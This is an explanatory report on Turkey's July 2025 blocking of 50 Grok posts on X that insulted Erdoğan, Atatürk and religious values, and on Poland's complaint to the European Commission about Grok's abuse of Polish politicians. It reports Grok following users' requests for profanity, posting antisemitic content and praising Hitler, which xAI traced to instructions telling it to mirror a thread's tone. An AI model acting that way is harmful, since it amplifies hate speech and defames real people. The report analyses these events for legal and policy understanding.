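# Turkey's court order against Grok posts insulting Erdoğan, July 2025

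## Grok on X and Turkish law on insult and blocking before July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, publishes answers on the social network X. On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered access blocked to 50 of Grok's posts for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, religious values, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The court had no law on chatbots, but it could draw on insult offences from 1951 and 2004 and an internet law from 2007, all of which lawmakers had written with human speakers in mind.

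### How Grok posts on X

X users can ask Grok for a public answer by writing @grok in a post, often a reply to someone else's, along with a question or instruction. Grok's language model processes the request and its surrounding context, can search X and the web, and writes a reply by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Grok's account then posts the reply without an editor reviewing it. Like any other post, the reply has its own web address, and anyone can read, quote or repost it. Grok does not answer every tag, and most of its replies reach few readers.

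heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported that users could tag Grok in posts from early March 2025, about four months before the court acted. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that the researchers Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged Grok to ask for a fact check. They put all such requests to Grok and the rival bot Perplexity at almost 1.4 million, or 7.6% of people's interactions with the two, which implies roughly 18 million interactions in total.

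Grok also answers privately, in its own app and inside X. X says on its help page that users open Grok from an icon in the navigation bar and can delete their conversation history. It also warns that Grok may confidently state wrong facts. A court can list the address of a public reply in a blocking order, but a private answer normally has no public address, and only the person who asked sees it.

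Grok and X already belonged to the same company in July 2025. xAI had acquired X's parent on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Five months later xAI took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). X's head of product now calls X a product of SpaceXAI, "a division of SpaceX", in a post quoted in Hutchinson's *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). A Turkish order to X about Grok therefore goes to the business that also makes Grok, whereas an order about Perplexity's account on X would reach only the company hosting the account.

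### Three insult offences

Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code makes it a crime to insult the president. According to the English text in PEN Norway's *Legal Report on Indictment Sedef Kabas* (2023), the penalty is one to four years in prison, increased by one sixth if the offender acts in public, and prosecution requires the permission of the Minister of Justice. The range for a public post is therefore 14 months to four years and eight months.

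Law No. 5816, which parliament passed in 1951, protects the memory of Atatürk. Anyone who publicly insults or curses it faces one to three years in prison, and the sentence rises by half if the offense is committed through the press or in a public place. The law also punishes damage to statues of Atatürk, for which sentences can be added together. In *Murat Vural v. Turkey* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the freedom of expression of a man whom its courts had sentenced to more than 13 years for pouring paint on such statues.

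Article 216/3 of the Penal Code carries the lightest penalty, six months to one year, for publicly denigrating the religious values of a section of the population. Unlike Article 299 and Law No. 5816, it applies only if the act is capable of disturbing public peace.

A language model cannot stand trial for any of these offences, so a prosecutor would have to charge the user who typed the request, or someone at the company, and prove intent. A blocking order avoids this problem because it requires only a text and its web address.

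Turkey brings thousands of prosecutions a year for insulting the president. Justice Ministry data that Reuters reported in October 2021 show 31,297 investigations, 7,790 cases and 3,325 convictions for 2020. Complete figures for later years are hard to find. In July 2025 Turkey's Constitutional Court found that the ministry had violated freedom of expression by failing to provide separate statistics on Article 299. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Memorandum following the Commissioner’s visit to Türkiye* (2026) notes that the ministry had apparently still not released them. Esila Ayık, a university student, spent 40 days in jail in 2025 for holding a banner that called Erdoğan a dictator, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey should scrap obsolete and unjustified offense of insulting the president*.

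Turkey's Constitutional Court upheld Article 299 in December 2016, and its *Press Release Concerning the Decision on Insult Against the President* (2017) sets out the official defence of the law. The court reasoned that the president represents the unity of the state and the nation, so an insult to the president also attacks the state, and the legislature may punish it more heavily than an insult to an ordinary official. The judges accepted that people in power must tolerate harsher criticism than others, but held that defamation falls outside free expression. They also thought the penalty flexible enough, because a court can convert it to a fine or suspend it.

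Five years later the European Court of Human Rights rejected the core of this reasoning in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021). Şorli had shared a caricature and a photograph of Erdoğan on Facebook with satirical comments. The police took him into custody, a judge ordered pre-trial detention, and a court sentenced him to eleven months and twenty days, suspended for five years. The European judges agreed that the punishment had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, the protection of reputation. But they held that a state's interest in its president's reputation could not justify a special law with heavier penalties. The Constitutional Court had counted suspension in the law's favour, but the European judges found that even a suspended sentence would discourage people from speaking on public matters. They unanimously found a violation, traced it to the drafting of Article 299 itself, and indicated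 that Turkey should bring the law into line with the Convention. Article 299 was still in force when the Ankara court ruled on Grok.

### How Article 8/A works

Article 8 of Turkey's internet law, Law No. 5651, allows content to be blocked for a fixed list of offences. The list includes crimes against Atatürk's memory but not insulting the president or denigrating religious values. A court needs another basis to block content for those offences, usually Article 8/A, which parliament added in March 2015 for cases where delay would cause harm.

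The Freedom of Expression Association's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* describes the procedure in detail. The association, İFÖD by its Turkish initials, is a campaigning group that records blocking orders in a project called EngelliWeb. Article 8/A has four grounds: the right to life and the safety of persons and property; national security and public order; the prevention of crime; and public health. A judge can order removal or blocking directly on any of them. The urgent route starts with the executive:

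1. The Presidency, or a ministry, asks the head of the telecommunications regulator, BTK, to act. The Presidency may rely on all four grounds, a ministry on all but the first, the right to life and the safety of persons and property.
2. BTK's head decides and immediately notifies internet providers and whoever publishes or hosts the content.
3. They must comply at once, and within four hours at the latest.
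4. BTK's head has 24 hours to send the measure for approval to a criminal judgeship of peace, a single-judge court that handles requests during investigations.
5. The judge has 48 hours to rule.

A post can therefore be inaccessible for most of three days before a judge rules on it. According to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Conclusion and General Assessment*, a law of April 2026 shortens the four-hour limit for carrying out urgent Article 8/A decisions to one hour for social networks with more than ten million daily visits, starting on 1 November 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

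Article 8/A also limits the scope of an order, which should cover only the page, section or post that breaks the law. A whole site may be blocked only where blocking the single address is technically impossible or would not stop the violation. Blocking a single post on X depends on the company's cooperation, because internet providers cannot see which post a user opens over an encrypted connection and can only block all of X or none of it. X can withhold a single post in Turkey while leaving it visible elsewhere.

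The Constitutional Court has tried to keep Article 8/A narrow. In a 2019 judgment on a complaint by the publisher of the newspaper *BirGün*, it allowed urgent blocking only for a "prima facie violation", meaning content that is obviously unlawful without closer inquiry and clearly threatens public order. The judge must show a concrete link between the content and the danger, and explain why blocking is necessary and proportionate. In a 2023 case brought by the company Artı Media, the court found fault with Article 8/A itself and asked parliament to rewrite it, which parliament had not done by the end of 2025.

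İFÖD's main finding is that the lower courts ignore all this. It says that none of the 1,388 Article 8/A decisions it identified from 2020 to the end of 2025 applied the prima facie test. That claim calls for some caution, because İFÖD does not have the text of every decision and its founders are suing Turkey at the European Court of Human Rights over Article 8/A. For 606 of the X accounts blocked in spring 2025, it could not establish which decision was responsible. But İFÖD also reports evidence against its own thesis. In September 2025, an Ankara judge who blocked 50 profiles for sharing footage of a stabbing explained how the images could harm children, and an Istanbul judge lifted the block on a whole services website because blocking one page would have been enough. The rarity of these exceptions makes the general pattern more believable, although no one could verify that none of the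 decisions applied the test.

### From personal reputation to national security

Until October 2024, Article 9 of Law No. 5651 gave politicians and businessmen an easier way to remove news stories they disliked. People could request the removal of content on the grounds that it violated their personality rights, which in Turkish law include honour and reputation. A judge had to decide within 24 hours, without a hearing. İFÖD counted 8,793 such decisions against 49,533 news items in about ten years. The Constitutional Court annulled the article in October 2023 because it lacked judicial safeguards, and judges stopped issuing decisions under it on 10 October 2024.

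People continued to complain, some by seeking injunctions in the civil courts and some by relying on a neighbouring article on privacy. Many turned to Article 8/A, which meant presenting damage to their reputation as a matter of national security or public order. The clearest example is from Edirne in August 2025, when a judge blocked 327 addresses under Article 8/A although the businessman who made the request had expressly cited personality rights and private life. In April an Istanbul judge had used the article against 95 addresses with reporting on a construction company's public tenders, including two notices by İFÖD about earlier blocks. An insult to the president is easy to present in these terms, since the Constitutional Court already treats it as an offence against the state.

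İFÖD's figures for Article 8/A show a steep rise between 2024 and 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 71 | 179 |
| Courts issuing them | 35 | 78 |
| Addresses blocked | 828 | more than 6,300 |
| Whole X accounts | 20 | 995 |
| Single posts on X | 285 | 1,592 |
| News items | 127 | 2,118 |
| YouTube videos | 27 | 706 |

The number of decisions is the least remarkable change, because 2024 was a quiet year and courts had issued 471 in 2022. The average decision covered about 35 addresses, up from about 12. The jump in blocked X accounts owes far more to the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, whom police detained on 19 March 2025, than to the end of Article 9. İFÖD counted 985 blocked X accounts between that day and the end of April, nearly as many as the total for the whole year. They included student groups, women's organisations and two accounts with no followers.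 The loss of Article 9 probably shows more in the news items, although that row also includes protest coverage.

There is a case for a power like Article 8/A. Some content does harm within hours, and the Constitutional Court has accepted urgent blocking as an exceptional measure. A good share of the requests that İFÖD examined from the gendarmerie, Turkey's rural police force, targeted illegal betting, obscenity and drug sales, and the government presented the 2026 amendments as child protection. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights objects that the courts interpret national security and public order broadly and give no reasons specific to the content. The stabbing decision suggests that a judge can meet that objection in a few sentences.

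X complied with 85.66% of Turkish removal requests in the second half of 2024, and only one other country sent it more requests, according to Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Companies Should Resist Turkish State Censorship*. When a court ordered the blocking of İmamoğlu's account, which had 9.7 million followers, X hid the account in Turkey and then challenged the order in court.

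## The outburst of July 2025 and the Ankara court order

In June 2025 Musk promised an upgrade to Grok, complaining of "far too much garbage" in AI models trained on uncorrected data, as Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* recalled. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly and that users should notice a difference. Four days later Grok was praising Hitler and, in Turkish, swearing at Erdoğan. In Turkish time, which is ten hours ahead of California's in summer, the main events ran as follows:

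| Time in Turkey | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| 6 July | xAI announces a change to Grok's instructions |
| 8 July, about 09:00 | A faulty update to Grok's public account goes live |
| 8 July, mainly late in the day | Grok posts insults in Turkish |
| 9 July, 01:13 | xAI switches off Grok's public replies |
| 9 July, early | The Ankara court issues its order on 50 posts |
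| 9 July, by mid-afternoon | Turkey's transport minister threatens to ban X |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and explains the fault |

The 6 July change was to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, the change reportedly allowed Grok to make politically incorrect statements as long as it supported them with argument, and told it to treat mainstream media as potentially biased. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

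On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Most of the Turkish posts were replies to users who wanted Grok to swear. Bianet's *Turkish prosecutors investigate X's Grok AI after offensive content targeting Erdoğan, Atatürk* describes users asking for profanity about political leaders, public figures and social media personalities. Grok complied, and some of its replies also insulted the targets' mothers and wives. The pro-government channel A Haber reported vulgarities about Erdoğan's late mother, according to The Week's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update and starts sharing antisemitic* (2025). Prosecutors also complained of remarks about Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad.

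Grok also produced ordinary political criticism. The blog post *Grok gone mad and banned in Türkiye* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok told a user that Erdoğan's party was hard to beat "through democratic means". It is unclear whether that reply was among the 50 that the court blocked. The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) calls the blocked posts "satirical and critical", which is hard to reconcile with Bianet's account of explicit abuse. Bianet has had its own reports blocked under Article 8/A, so it has little reason to exaggerate in the prosecutors' favour. İFÖD's description probably understates how abusive at least some of the posts were.

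### xAI's explanation

xAI published its account of the fault on 12 July, with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It put the blame on an update to code that runs before a request reaches the @grok bot, and said that the language model itself was not at fault. The update added a set of old instructions, which xAI had meant to retire, to the ones Grok was already using.

The Dutch-language page *groks instructies* reproduces the statement with the full list. The old instructions told Grok to be "maximally based", a slang term for being unafraid of controversy, and not to defer to mainstream authority or media. They also told it to reply in the language of the post it was answering. xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing or changing parts of a system to see which ones cause an effect, and singled out three lines:

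- Grok should tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines together led Grok to follow the tone of a thread when it should have refused, and to reinforce hate speech users had already introduced. An abusive request in Turkish would therefore tend to get an abusive reply. xAI did not mention Turkey, but its explanation fits the Turkish posts at least as well as it fits the praise of Hitler.

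The timing fits too. The faulty update was live from about 09:00 on 8 July until 01:13 on 9 July, Turkish time, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* dates the Turkish posts to late on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July in California, no later than 22:00 in Turkey. Some of the insults may therefore have appeared while its staff were investigating and had left Grok running.

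The faulty update may not account for all 50 posts. Bianet reports that users began asking for profanity after the update of 6 July. The state-run Anadolu Agency, in Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches investigation into offensive posts by Grok AI* (2025), places the swearing "on Tuesday in particular", so some may have occurred on other days. Neither İFÖD nor the press gives times for the posts. If any date from before 09:00 on 8 July, the faulty update cannot explain them, and the most likely cause would be the prompt change two days earlier, which xAI left out of its explanation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that under xAI's revised prompt, Grok was still to assume bias in the media, and now on X as well, and to trust its own "knowledge and values".

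Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Reports on the Turkish case support him, since they describe people asking for insults and getting them. But people can ask any chatbot for insults, and the request does no harm if the chatbot declines. Sadi Evren Şeker, a computing professor at Istanbul University, said in Yeni Şafak's *AI chatbot Grok's swearing spurs debate over ethical dangers* (2025) that people on X had tested how far they could push Grok, and that anyone who worked on it could have prevented the replies.

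xAI's description of its safety checks points to a gap. The company says it tests a new version of the language model before connecting it to @grok, and then tests the two together. The fault arrived with a code change and no new model, so these checks may never have run. xAI added further "pre-release processes" afterwards. It had also blamed a change to Grok's system two months earlier, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and the company cited an "unauthorized modification".

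xAI says the fault affected only Grok's public account and none of its other services. The Californian broadcaster KEYT reported that users could still talk to Grok privately while the account was frozen.

### What the court ordered

The Ankara chief prosecutor's office announced early on 9 July that it had opened proceedings on its own initiative over Grok's statements about Atatürk, the president and the Prophet, and had applied to a court for an access ban. The court approved the request early that day, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025), and the order went to the telecommunications regulator, BTK, for enforcement. The prosecutors applied directly to a judge and did not need Article 8/A's urgent route, because they got their ruling within hours of the posts. By then xAI had probably switched off Grok's public replies, so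 the order concerned posts that were still online and could do little about new ones.

İFÖD identifies the ruling as decision 2025/8170 of the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, dated 9 July 2025. It covers 50 posts and was issued under Article 8/A on grounds of national security and public order.

Those grounds do not match the accusation. The prosecutors alleged the offences of insulting the president, Atatürk's memory and religious values, none of which is a crime against national security. Article 8/A requires a danger but no finding that anyone has committed an offence, so the prosecutors had to present the insults as a danger.

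They had few alternatives, since Article 9 was no longer in force and Article 8 would have covered only the posts about Atatürk. Article 8/A could cover all 50 posts at once. But the prevention of crime, another ground in Article 8/A, would have suited an insult case better than national security.

The public-order argument is strongest for the posts about religion, because theirs is the only alleged offence that requires a threat to public peace. Eight days before the July order, an Istanbul judge used Article 8/A against the satirical magazine *LeMan* over a cartoon that allegedly denigrated religious values. For the insults to Erdoğan, the argument depends on treating an attack on the president as an attack on the state, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the core of that reasoning in 2021. It is harder still to see how swearing at Atatürk, who died in 1938, endangers national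 security, although it angers many Turks.

The judge could have tried to show the danger of each post. According to İFÖD, the judge, like all the other judges, did not apply the Constitutional Court's prima facie test. Some of the abuse might well have counted as obviously unlawful, but the judge would also have had to explain what harm the posts were likely to cause.

X deleted some of the 50 posts and withheld the rest in Turkey. Neither İFÖD nor Bianet says how many fell into each group. The court order does not account for all the deletions, because xAI was already removing posts for its own reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), published at 04:08 Turkish time on 9 July, reports that after the antisemitic comments, the company promised to remove posts.

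### Reports of a nationwide ban

Many readers got the impression that Turkey had banned Grok. Bianet announced a "nationwide access ban", and an early Reuters story was headlined *Turkey blocks X's Grok chatbot for alleged insults to Erdogan*. Reuters changed this to "some content from Grok" after the first version had spread. *Grok gone mad and banned in Türkiye* also said that BTK had enforced a block on the chatbot.

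Prosecutors made the mistake easy by referring to an access ban in their statement without saying what it covered. But evidence against a full ban was available from the start. Bianet noted in the same article that Grok was still accessible in Turkey, and the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that day that no restriction on Grok itself was in force. Grok was still available several days later, when Global Voices asked it about the ruling for *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*. Grok replied that it was not "banned outright", which was correct, although a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its own legal position.

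In September 2025 Bianet wrote that a court had issued a ban order on Grok as part of the July investigation, that this order was separate from the ruling on the 50 posts, and that nobody had implemented it. İFÖD's annual report lists no such order. Neither does *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025), which describes the July decision as a block on some of Grok's posts. The simplest explanation is that Bianet never corrected its first report of a nationwide ban and later mistook that ban for a second order.

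The court may have issued a second, wider order in July. Hürriyet Daily News says the prosecutors applied to block "specific posts and accounts linked to Grok", and Anadolu says the restrictions covered accounts as well as posts. İFÖD's records are also incomplete, as it could not identify the decision behind the September order against Grok's whole account. It is known that one order of 9 July covered 50 posts and that X carried it out. Any wider order that month had no visible effect.

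### The minister's threats and the criminal investigation

Uraloğlu told reporters in Ankara on 9 July that Turkey had not completely banned Grok but would do so if necessary. Speaking to Bloomberg the same day, he threatened to ban X itself unless the company took steps to prevent such content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Turkey Slams Musk's X Over Profanity in Latest Challenge to Grok* (2025).

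The two threats were similar in practice, because without X's help, internet providers could have stopped Grok's replies only by blocking the whole platform. On the day of the order, Bianet questioned whether anyone could isolate Grok without affecting X.

The minister held the people who build and run the system responsible. He said that AI is software and "acts within the boundaries and permissions you give it", so he found it unacceptable for Grok "to insult people upon request". He acknowledged that users had asked for the insults but did not accept that as an excuse.

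Accounts of the talks with X differ. Reuters reported that Uraloğlu said the authorities would discuss the matter with the company. Daily Sabah reported him as saying they had already met X's representatives and asked them to remove some content, though he did not say when. Hürriyet Daily News puts the number of takedown requests at over 50, so the requests may have been for the posts on the court's list. The full ban did not follow that month.

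Gönenç Gürkaynak, a lawyer who represents X in Turkey, confirmed the criminal investigation. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* quotes him as saying he could not have predicted that Grok would "one day face direct criminal prosecution". But the reports name no human suspect. Anadolu still described the investigation as open on 17 July, and no indictment or decision to close the case appears to have become public since.

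Anadolu's report suggests why, since it says the prosecutors considered an investigation necessary to restrict access and have content removed. If that was the main purpose, they had achieved it on the first day. A trial would have required a human defendant.

### Was it the first censorship of Grok?

Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, wrote on 9 July that Turkey had become the first country to censor Grok, a claim that news outlets widely repeated. Reuters reported that the prosecutors' office had called the decision Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool, and Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* called it the country's first censorship of AI content.

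Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) reports that the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted traced four Grok posts that Turkish courts had blocked in February 2025, on the same grounds but over allegations unrelated to the insults. If that is right, the July order was not Turkey's first against Grok's posts or AI content, contrary to earlier claims. The July order was much larger and drew far more attention, which may be why nobody noticed the earlier one at the time.

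The February date seems to conflict with heise online's report that users could tag Grok in posts only from early March. Some users may have had the feature earlier, or the date may be wrong. Expression Interrupted's list also does not cover every blocked Grok post, since the 12 it found do not include the 50 from July.

Turkey is still the first country known to have blocked individual Grok posts, since an earlier Turkish order would only move the date back and no earlier case from another country has come to light. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok itself over sexualised images in January 2026, and Reuters called it the first country to do so (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*).

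## Poland's complaint and the European Commission's response

On 8 July 2025, the day of the Turkish insults, Grok also posted abuse about Polish politicians, mostly the prime minister, Donald Tusk. In one post, it called Tusk a "fucking traitor" who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU. The post drew more than 880,000 views before it was deleted, according to the English-language news site Notes from Poland. Another, with about 15,000 views, accused him of years of servility to the former German chancellor Angela Merkel and to Brussels. When a user asked Grok to retell a 1980s crisis in Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film, it replied with obscene insults to Tusk and his wife, Małgorzata, who had discussed the episode in a book.

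As in Turkey, Grok was replying to users, but many of the Polish posts were clearly political. Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative opposition party, regularly accuses Tusk of serving German interests, and Grok repeated the accusation five weeks after Tusk's candidate lost the presidential election. Grok also abused PiS politicians, calling Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister, a "smartass in a suit" who had got rich on EU funds. It also attacked the PiS leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and the late Pope John Paul II, according to the Lemkin Institute's *Poland may block X over Grok AI’s hate-filled posts, minister warns* (2025), a repost of a report by the broadcaster TVP World.

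PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports that a Polish fact-checker asked Grok about the posts, and it replied that Musk's update had made it "more 'based' and right-wing". The instructions that xAI published four days later partly support that answer. They told Grok to be "maximally based", but none of the lines that xAI blamed told it to favour the right.

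### Gawkowski's interview and letter

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, responded on 9 July with a radio interview and a letter to Brussels. He told RMF FM that his ministry would report the matter to the European Commission, the EU's executive, so that it could investigate "and possibly impose a fine on X", according to Wlodarczak-Semczuk's *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*. He spoke of "a higher level of hate speech, which is driven by algorithms".

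He also raised the possibility of shutting down X in Poland. UNN's *Poland wants the EU to fine Elon Musk's xAI after obscene comments* has the fullest account of this part of the interview. Gawkowski said that the Electronic Communications Act offered ways to close the platform, including a decision by the telecommunications regulator, UKE, and that the government could also consider new rules. He added, "No one is planning this today, just to be clear". Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2025) omits that remark and quotes him as saying "I do not exclude such an outcome".

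Gawkowski named UKE as a body that could act, but there is no sign that he formally asked it to. UKE could have done little under EU platform law anyway. A document from about July 2025 on gov.pl, the Polish government's website, says UKE's role under that law is limited to technical and organisational matters and gives it no basis for decisions against citizens or companies. The Turkish transport minister threatened to ban X on the same day, but he had a court order and a regulator that could enforce it.

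Gawkowski addressed the letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. According to heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*, Euractiv published the letter, in which he complained of "erratic replies full of swear words", many of them defamatory. He asked the Commission to investigate an alleged breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and to prevent "further abuses of the fundamental rights of EU citizens". Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* quotes him as arguing that the harm had arisen not "by accident, but by design", because an update had told Grok not to hesitate to make politically incorrect statements. He also cited systemic risks to fundamental rights, according to Tar's *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (2025).

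Judging by xAI's later explanation, Gawkowski was at least partly right, because the company wrote the instructions on purpose, even if it switched on the worst of them by accident. Whether xAI acted on purpose matters less in law than he suggested in his letter, because the DSA covers risks from how a service functions as well as from its design.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA places its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated X, then called Twitter, as one in April 2023. Grok itself had no such designation in July 2025, but X had built it into the platform. Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier cited this integration as the reason X had to assess the risks Grok posed.

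Vergnolle's (2026) legal analysis, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, supports him. She examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also covers. Her argument is strongest for the public @grok account and weaker for Grok's separate app, which people can use without opening X.

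The procedure has five main steps:

1. Under Article 34, X must identify and assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, including gender-based violence.
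2. Under Article 35, X must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as redesigning a feature, testing its algorithms or moderating content differently.
3. X sends its assessments to the Commission, which alone enforces these duties. The Commission can demand information, open formal proceedings, carry out inspections and impose interim measures.
4. If the Commission suspects a breach, it issues preliminary findings. The company can read the file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its view.
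5. The Commission can then adopt a decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

Kroet adds that the Commission could count the revenue of Musk's other companies if it held him personally liable. Poland could not itself investigate X under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Ireland's media regulator supervises X's other DSA duties because X has its EU base in Ireland. National authorities lose their powers over a suspected breach once the Commission opens formal proceedings on it.

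The Commission would examine whether X had foreseen that Grok might post abuse, and what X had done to prevent it. Nobody in this procedure has to decide whether Grok may call Tusk a traitor. Virkkunen (2026) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to national and other EU laws. The Ankara judge, by contrast, listed 50 specific posts, which X deleted or hid. X could break the DSA without publishing any illegal posts, or comply with it even though some got through.

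The DSA's approach suits a chatbot better than a list of addresses, which can cover only replies Grok has already written. But it gives no quick relief to the person insulted, and "harm to fundamental rights" is broad enough to leave the Commission a great deal of discretion. It is unclear whether X must make a new assessment when xAI rewrites a few lines of Grok's instructions. The launch of public tagging in March 2025 looks like a new function with a critical impact on risk. The prompt change of 6 July 2025 is harder to classify, yet a change of that size can transform a chatbot's behaviour between annual assessments.

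### Poland's own law and the AI Act

Poland asked the Commission to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), which Poland itself had not fully put into effect. The Commission had taken Poland to the EU's top court over the delay in May 2025, and in January 2026 Poland was still one of five countries without a national DSA coordinator, according to Polskie Radio (2026).

The Polish parliament passed a bill to fix this, which would also have given the authorities a power closer to Turkey's. Polskie Radio's *Polish digital minister urges swift signature of online content law* (2026) reports that officials could have ordered the blocking of content linked to 27 prohibited acts. The author would have had two days to respond and 14 days to challenge a decision in court. It is unclear who would have counted as the author of a Grok post. The prohibited acts included incitement to hatred and insults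 on national, ethnic, racial or religious grounds, which fits the antisemitic posts much better than the swearing at Tusk.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, had warned that the law implementing the DSA could be used to suppress criticism, but in January 2026 the group called for the DSA to be implemented urgently to protect children. Gawkowski also pressed for the bill that month, citing new abuses by Grok. President Karol Nawrocki, who had beaten Tusk's candidate in June, vetoed the bill on 9 January. According to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*, he objected that the bill would introduce "administrative censorship".

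The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, took effect on 2 August 2025, shortly after the July posts. They require makers of these models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, and makers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

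These duties might not have prevented the outburst even if they had been in force, because they apply to the model and xAI blamed code that ran before a request reached the model. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, also says in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that much of the Act is still vague despite a voluntary code of practice.

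The MEP Sandro Gozi argued in Renew Europe's *Lessons from Grok unsupervised platforms go wrong every damn time* (2025) that either the Commission was failing to apply the law properly or there was a "regulatory vacuum" for AI-generated content. The first explanation is more convincing for Grok's public replies, because X already had a duty to assess them. The case for a gap in the law is stronger for private answers in the separate app.

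### Free speech and the right to receive information

In the radio interview Gawkowski also said that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, gave Index on Censorship "a hard 'no'" on whether Grok has rights of its own, and added that even a right to free expression would not protect hate speech in Europe.

Restricting a chatbot's output may still affect people's freedom of speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to express them. Calvet-Bademunt argues on this basis that, because more and more people find information through chatbots, heavy restrictions on the answers reduce the range of views they can reach, even when nobody else sees those answers.

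This objection is stronger for some of the posts about Tusk than for others. The obscenities told readers very little, and banning them would have deprived the public of almost nothing. But Grok also accused him of selling out Poland, as PiS politicians regularly do, and voters may want to hear that accusation and judge it. A rule that let the state remove the same opinion merely because software had worded it would restrict political debate between people.

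Users also express themselves through Grok. The person who asked for the gangster version of Tusk's marriage chose its subject and style, as someone might when commissioning a sketch from a comedian. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, rejects the idea that AI has independent rights, but he told Index on Censorship that anyone who draws "a bright line between human expression and AI expression" is out of touch with reality.

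The right to receive information does not oblige xAI to supply insults, and xAI was free to delete them. The right also does not rule out a duty to test a chatbot before release. The free-speech objection is much stronger against the shutdown of X that Gawkowski refused to rule out, because blocking X would also have silenced its human users in Poland, who do have freedom of speech.

### What the Commission did

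On 10 July 2025 Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received Gawkowski's letter and would reply "in due course". No reply has become public. Kolodny reports in *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts* that the Commission then called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting on 15 July.

On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok. The request included questions on "the antisemitic content generated by @grok in mid-2025", according to the Commission press release that IT-Online reprints. This is the closest the Commission is known to have come to acting on Poland's complaint. The release does not mention the insults to Polish politicians.

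Newman (2025) reported in *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports* that in November Grok allegedly denied that the Nazis had used gas for mass murder. According to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025), Regnier called the output "appalling" and repeated that X had to act against risks relating to Grok. The Commission still did not open a formal case.

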